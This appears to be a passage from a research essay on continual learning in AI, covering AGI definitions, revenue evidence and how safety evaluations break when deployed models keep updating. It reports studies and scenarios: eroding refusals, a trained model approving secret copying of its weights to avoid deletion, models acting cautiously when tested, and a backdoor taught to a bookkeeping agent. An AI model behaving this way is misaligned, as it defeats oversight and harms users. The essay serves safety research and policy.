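Epoch AI has also used the board game Earthborne Rangers to test whether AI agents get better with practice, which neither of these tests measures. One playthrough of the part used in the test takes people two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of hours. The AI systems had the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and they played 10 or 30 times. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of the games would count, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. The systems showed very little sign of improving.

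This is better evidence for a gap in lasting learning than any of the failed office tasks, because it follows the same agents through repeated attempts at one activity. It also fits the results of *Continual Learning Bench*, where notes helped most when there were stable facts to discover. Here the agents had most of the facts from the start but still had to learn good strategy, which is harder to write down. But the systems all relied on notes, so the result cannot show that training the weights on 30 games would have worked better. Thirty games is also very little data for most training methods.

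### What revenue adds

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used what customers will pay as a cruder test of whether models can do whole jobs. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he reasoned that companies would gladly spend trillions on AGIs. The laboratories' revenue was far smaller, and he concluded that their models were far less capable than human workers. He rejected the common explanation that revenue is low because businesses are slow to adopt new technology. A true AGI would be easier to take on than a person, he argued, because it could read all of a company's files within minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. He expected revenue to reach the hundreds of billions by 2030 without all knowledge work having been automated.

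The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

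Both men can be right. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion, then $100 billion is only 0.5% of their wages, so the models still clearly fail Patel's test. But Todd's figures are evidence against a different belief, that models without lasting learning would soon run out of paying uses. They also make Patel's figure for 2030 look low.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI does, however, because AI can be very cheap. If an expert charges $400 a day, GPT-6 Astra, which did a day's calculation for $2.33, brought in 0.6% as much revenue for the same work. If all AI work were that cheap, $100 billion in revenue would correspond to about $17 trillion of human labour. Nobody believes AI did that much in 2026, but the example shows low revenue can reflect low prices as well as limited ability. Patel's argument works best for jobs in which employers still pay a full salary although a far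 cheaper AI is available, as Patel does for his video editors.

### Which definitions require continual learning

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it spoke of an "AGI era". The phrase includes no test that a model could pass or fail, and whether the evidence supports it depends on how AGI is defined.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The definition doesn't mention learning, so a frozen model would qualify if it did the work, and the persistence claim remains a factual question. Evidence from freelance projects and from Epoch's office indicates that models have not met this standard.

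A definition based on tasks is easier to satisfy. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks for an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He admits that this leaves out most jobs, in which computer work is only one part. He concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets the definition but falls short because its abilities are still uneven. This definition does not require lasting learning either, and the physics results count heavily in the model's favour.

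*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares an AI with a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10%. One of them is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero on that ability. A frozen model that was perfect at everything else but retained nothing between sessions would score 90%. Because the paper defines AGI as a score of 100%, the claim that AGI requires persistent learning is true by definition.

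Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence by what a system can do, so their definition does not require a system to change its weights. But they regard a very long context window as compensating for missing memory rather than as a form of memory, and they suggest that an adapter that keeps adjusting could provide actual memory.

How much the missing 10% matters depends on how the scores are combined. In an ordinary average it is a small shortfall, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the same model zero. A reader of Hong and colleagues notes that one method that penalises uneven profiles lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%.

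In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the creator of the ARC series of reasoning tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. He argues that skill at a task does not prove intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. By Chollet's definition, an AGI must learn while in use, but it need not retain what it learns. An agent that mastered any unfamiliar game within an hour and forgot it overnight would do very well, except on skills that take longer than one session to learn.

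OpenAI reports on its launch page that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. This is impressive evidence of learning within a session, but how much it counts under Chollet's definition depends on how many similar games the model had practised in training. In Earthborne Rangers, by contrast, an agent has to carry lessons over from one long game to the next.

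| Definition of AGI | Does it require learning that lasts? | Does it require weights that change in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Only if the work turns out to need it | Only if the work turns out to need it |
| Most intellectual tasks on a computer (Mollick) | Only if the tasks turn out to need it | Only if the tasks turn out to need it |
| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes | No, though an adapter is one suggested remedy |
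| Efficient acquisition of new skills (Chollet) | Only for skills that take longer than a session | No |

None of the four definitions requires the weights to change, so the choice of definition cannot explain a disagreement about the weights claim.

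## Safety when a deployed model keeps changing

Whatever AGI requires, whether a model keeps learning after release matters for safety. Laboratories and government institutes test a model before release and rely on the results afterwards. That makes sense as long as people use the model they tested, which is true of a frozen model until the next version comes out.

At Davos in January 2026, Yejin Choi, an AI researcher who works on continual learning, argued that AI should learn while in use, as a baby does. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now works on safety, replied that once a system has changed enough, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". The transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) attributes this remark to Bengio, but Transformer attributes it to Choi. Choi thought the danger was a long way off. She hoped that a model that understood human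 norms and values from the start would build everything else on them.

### A month of nightly updates

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) follows an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its tests and then adjusts its weights as users accept, reject or correct its work. Suppose CodeBot updates every night for 30 days.

| Test result on release day | What happens during the month | Does the result still apply on day 30? |
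|---|---|---|
| It refuses to write malware | Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so training rewards giving in | No |
| It knows little about exploiting security flaws | Security researchers discuss flaws with it for legitimate purposes | No |
| It writes secure code by default | Hurried programmers accept shorter code that skips some checks | Doubtful |
| It cannot publish code without a person's approval | Nothing, because the harness enforces the rule | Yes, unless someone changes the harness |

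The changes to CodeBot's refusals and its knowledge of security flaws are examples from the essay, and both can happen without an attacker. A "no" in the table means that the old result is no longer evidence that CodeBot is safe, not that CodeBot has become dangerous. Repeating the test on day 30 may not show whether it is safe either, since CodeBot could have learned to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test.

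Slow changes are easy to miss. Suppose CodeBot refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests on release day, and each update makes it comply with 1% of those it still refused. A tester who compared each version with the previous night's would find at most ten new failures at a time. After 30 updates, CodeBot would refuse only about 740 of the requests. At the fastest rate for Cursor's Composer, one update every five hours, CodeBot would go through 144 updates in 30 days and refuse only about 235. Real erosion might level off or never begin, but a tester should compare each version with the one that passed the full tests rather than with the previous night's.

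### How ordinary work can change a model's values

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so new training can damage it like any other skill. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that this risk is inherent in fine-tuning, because even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage compounds when a model adapts to one field after another. It also cites earlier work in which as few as 100 hostile examples undid extensive safety training.

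If models lose their safety training through forgetting, methods that reduce forgetting should help. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested several of these, including EWC and forms of replay, on models with two to seven billion weights as they learned arithmetic problems, sentiment classification or programming. The methods largely preserved the models' safety training, even when the new data included harmful examples, and a replay method called DER worked best. These results are encouraging, but a model that learns daily would need the protection to last through 30 rounds of training in a month, on a far wider mixture of work.

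A model can also acquire new aims even if it remembers its safety training perfectly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this risk to the way jobs change people. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulating others. A laboratory can choose its training tasks with such effects in mind, but it has much less control over what thousands of employers reward. The essay also predicts that agents will reflect on conflicts between their goals, such as being helpful and being harmless. An agent with lasting memory could keep its conclusions and act on them for months.

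Patel knows of little research on keeping a model's character stable under constant updates. He compares the task to raising children, who go out and meet strange ideas after their parents have done what they can.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more trouble fooling real users than gaming a simulated test, so each attempt by Composer to cheat its reward becomes a bug report. This works when the cheating annoys the user, but someone who wanted malware and got it won't complain.

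### Beliefs that show only in some conversations

Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, tested whether a single new belief could change how a model behaves. The belief came from a fictional story in which a prestigious research consortium concludes in 2027 that the most advanced language models are moral persons. Juggins generated 6,903 documents consistent with this story, each about 1,000 tokens long, and trained Qwen3-32B on them three times over.

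The model then answered 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user because it resented unpaid, degrading work. The share of answers that sympathised with the AI rose from almost zero to 38%. Putting a summary of the story in the original model's context window, without any training, had a larger effect.

Juggins also had another AI question the trained model in seven scenarios, holding five conversations of up to 30 turns in each. In interviews about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the story applied only to certain 2027 models. In one conversation it approved of secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one in which it faced shutdown, it behaved much like the original. The remaining scenario was hard to interpret because training had also made the model invent tool calls.

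The experiment covered only one model and one belief, and Juggins did not put the prompted model through the same interviews. But it shows how a test could miss a change. The trained model seemed to need a cue, such as the year 2027, before the belief affected its answers. An inspector who tested only its response to shutdown would have found almost nothing.

Other experiments suggest that beliefs in the weights are harder to remove than beliefs in the context window. When Anthropic had an opponent argue against false facts, models trained on those facts mostly continued to assert them, while models that had only been given them in a prompt often stopped. After nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, one trained model still asserted that cakes bake at 450°F.

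A model may also apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts, as *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* showed using 1,320 unusual texts. The probability that the model gave a text's key words before training predicted how far the fact would spread, and two changes to the training reduced this spread by 50–95%. A developer could therefore screen some texts before training on them, which takes less work than searching for the damage later.

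### Planted lessons and copies that differ

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks how a laboratory that pools its users' lessons would stop someone from planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Suppose a fraudster poses as a customer and spends weeks teaching a company's bookkeeping agent that changes to a certain supplier's bank details need no confirmation. The lesson endangers only that company if it stays in the company's own notes, but a shared library could spread it to every company that deals with the supplier.

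The risk depends partly on how the copies' lessons are pooled. Averaging the weights of a thousand copies would dilute a lesson planted in one of them, just as it would dilute one copy's valuable discovery, but an attacker with hundreds of accounts could overcome the dilution. Filters would also be less effective than they are now, because a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset before training, whereas a continual learner could receive the same material one innocent-looking piece at a time.

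Bad lessons could also spread without an attacker. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports Alex Mallen's argument that an AI seeking long-term influence has a motive to pass its values on to later copies, so those values are especially likely to spread through a shared memory. The evidence so far is indirect. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate them in other conversations.

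Copies that do not pool what they learn become less alike. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all rather alike, and expects more variety once they learn from different experience. One advantage of variety is that a flaw one copy picks up at work need not affect the rest. But testing one copy then reveals much less about the others.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote she first gave in 2025, Stephanie Chan (2026) imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute. That makes 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 new versions a day. If a full set of tests took an hour for each version, developers would have to run 30,000 sets at once, around the clock. Chan adds that developers could not feasibly repeat the reinforcement learning that shapes a model's behaviour at anything like that rate.

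### Testing something that moves

Patel suggests inspecting the model monthly or quarterly instead of only once before release. The table shows how many updates would occur between inspections, and the average time until the next inspection if a harmful change appeared at a random moment.

| Time between inspections | Nightly updates | Updates every five hours | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 30 | 144 | 15 days |
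| Three months | 90 | 432 | 45 days |
| Six months | 180 | 864 | 90 days |

Testing every update would avoid the wait. Cursor already checks each new version of Composer for regressions, and a laboratory with one central model could run a moderate set of safety tests every night. But a model may learn to pass the tests. Switching off learning during a test prevents the model from training on it directly, but a developer that keeps releasing only the updates that pass still selects for models that do well on those particular questions. Some tests would therefore have to stay secret and change often.

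Chan suggests checks that need fewer resources and might still work after the model is updated, such as monitoring its internal activity while it works, or testing for consistency when the right answer may change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally well by day and by night, even if those laws change. She warns that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

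Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), think testing every update is infeasible when each user's copy learns separately. They propose putting copies through long simulated careers before release, pausing at intervals to test them, and using the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change. The developer could use these predictions to stop or reverse that copy's learning in time.

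They also explain why simulated careers might miss a danger. Tiny differences in experience could lead to very different behaviour later, as with the weather, or there could be a stable pattern of bad behaviour that no simulated career reached. Good careers, however many, cannot rule out a danger, although one bad career is enough to prove it exists. They propose favouring learning methods whose effects are predictable, though companies would have to choose those methods voluntarily.

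### Are readable notes safer?

A harmful note is easier to find and delete than a harmful pattern in the weights. If the weights are frozen, deleting all the notes also restores exactly the model that passed the tests.

But notes can greatly change behaviour while they are in place. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent running Qwen2.5-72B gained experience on ordinary programming problems, then received requests for harmful code. One version of the agent stored its experience in a memory, and another revised the sequence of steps it followed.

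| What changed | Refusals before and after | Successful attacks before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 46.3% → 11.9% | 53.1% → 75.0% |
| Sequence of steps | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

A deployed agent's behavior can drift even if its weights don't change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen when an agent saves actions that earned good feedback and retrieves them for requests that look similar. If its memory is full of completed programming tasks, the agent may be more inclined to complete the next one, even if it should refuse. Each saved action could look harmless to an inspector, because the harm comes from how the agent uses them together.

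Testing a frozen model with an empty memory is therefore not enough. Testers also need to give the model a realistic memory, and months of connected events are hard to fake. Notes still seem the safer choice, but only if someone monitors how they affect the agent's behaviour.

### Could developers simply decline?

In February 2026 Amodei told the journalist Ross Douthat that frozen weights had made alignment easier, since every copy is in effect the same person. He doubted that continual learning was necessary and suggested that doing without it might be one way to keep AI safe. He thought an international agreement to avoid continual learning was at least not hopeless.

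The main objection to Amodei's suggestion is Patel's account of competition. If keeping a model private for a few months would deprive a laboratory of valuable experience, giving up learning from use altogether would put it further behind every month. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is working on models that learn on the job, so his suggestion is not a company commitment.

The pressure to keep training deployed models depends on how much they gain from updating their weights. If frozen models with good notes can do nearly the same work, a company loses little by leaving the weights unchanged, and customers may prefer a product that doesn't change suddenly. If training on experience gives a large advantage, voluntary restraint will probably fail. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a similar prediction and adds that open-source developers would probably release unrestricted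 learners in any case.

An agreement would also have to define what it forbids. A ban on weights that change during a session would not affect Composer, whose weights are frozen between releases that may be only five hours apart. A minimum interval between updates, with full tests before each, would come closer to what Amodei wants. It would slow learning from use without ending it, and an inspector could check compliance by comparing a digital fingerprint of the deployed weights with that of the tested version. However, it would also slow repairs, because frequent updates allow a dangerous behavior to be trained out quickly.

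### Rules for models that learn after release

Patel concludes that governments should not commit to a safety regime now, because many proposals focus on the moment between training and release, which he expects to lose its meaning. His objection is sound against a law that requires only one examination, before release, but weaker against rules that already provide for updates, as the European Union's do.

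Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as a tool that screens job applicants, must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. For example, a hiring tool could adjust its scores within stated limits, but one that began to use a new kind of personal information would probably need a new assessment. The rule favours learning within limits set in advance, but a provider probably could not specify everything that a general agent might learn in an office. The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page predates an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, so the current wording may differ.

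Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Bengio helped to draw up, agree to run lighter tests on the most capable general-purpose models at trigger points, which they can define by time or by the amount of training. If a deliberate change undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, they complete a full reassessment before releasing it. They also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

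Nightly updates are hard to fit into this scheme because a month of training might undermine the safety case even if no single night's training does. The sensible reading is that a company should measure the total change since its last full assessment, a comparison that would have caught CodeBot's slow decline. Six months is also a long time for a model that changes every day, and Patel's proposal of monthly or quarterly inspections would be stricter. Such inspections would be a form of regulation, and they would also work for frozen models.

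Patel is more convincing when he says that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year. One central model that updates nightly and a million personal models that each learn separately would need very different inspections. A law can require companies to show that the model currently in use is still safe, and leave the schedule and the tests to guidance that regulators can revise as the technology changes.
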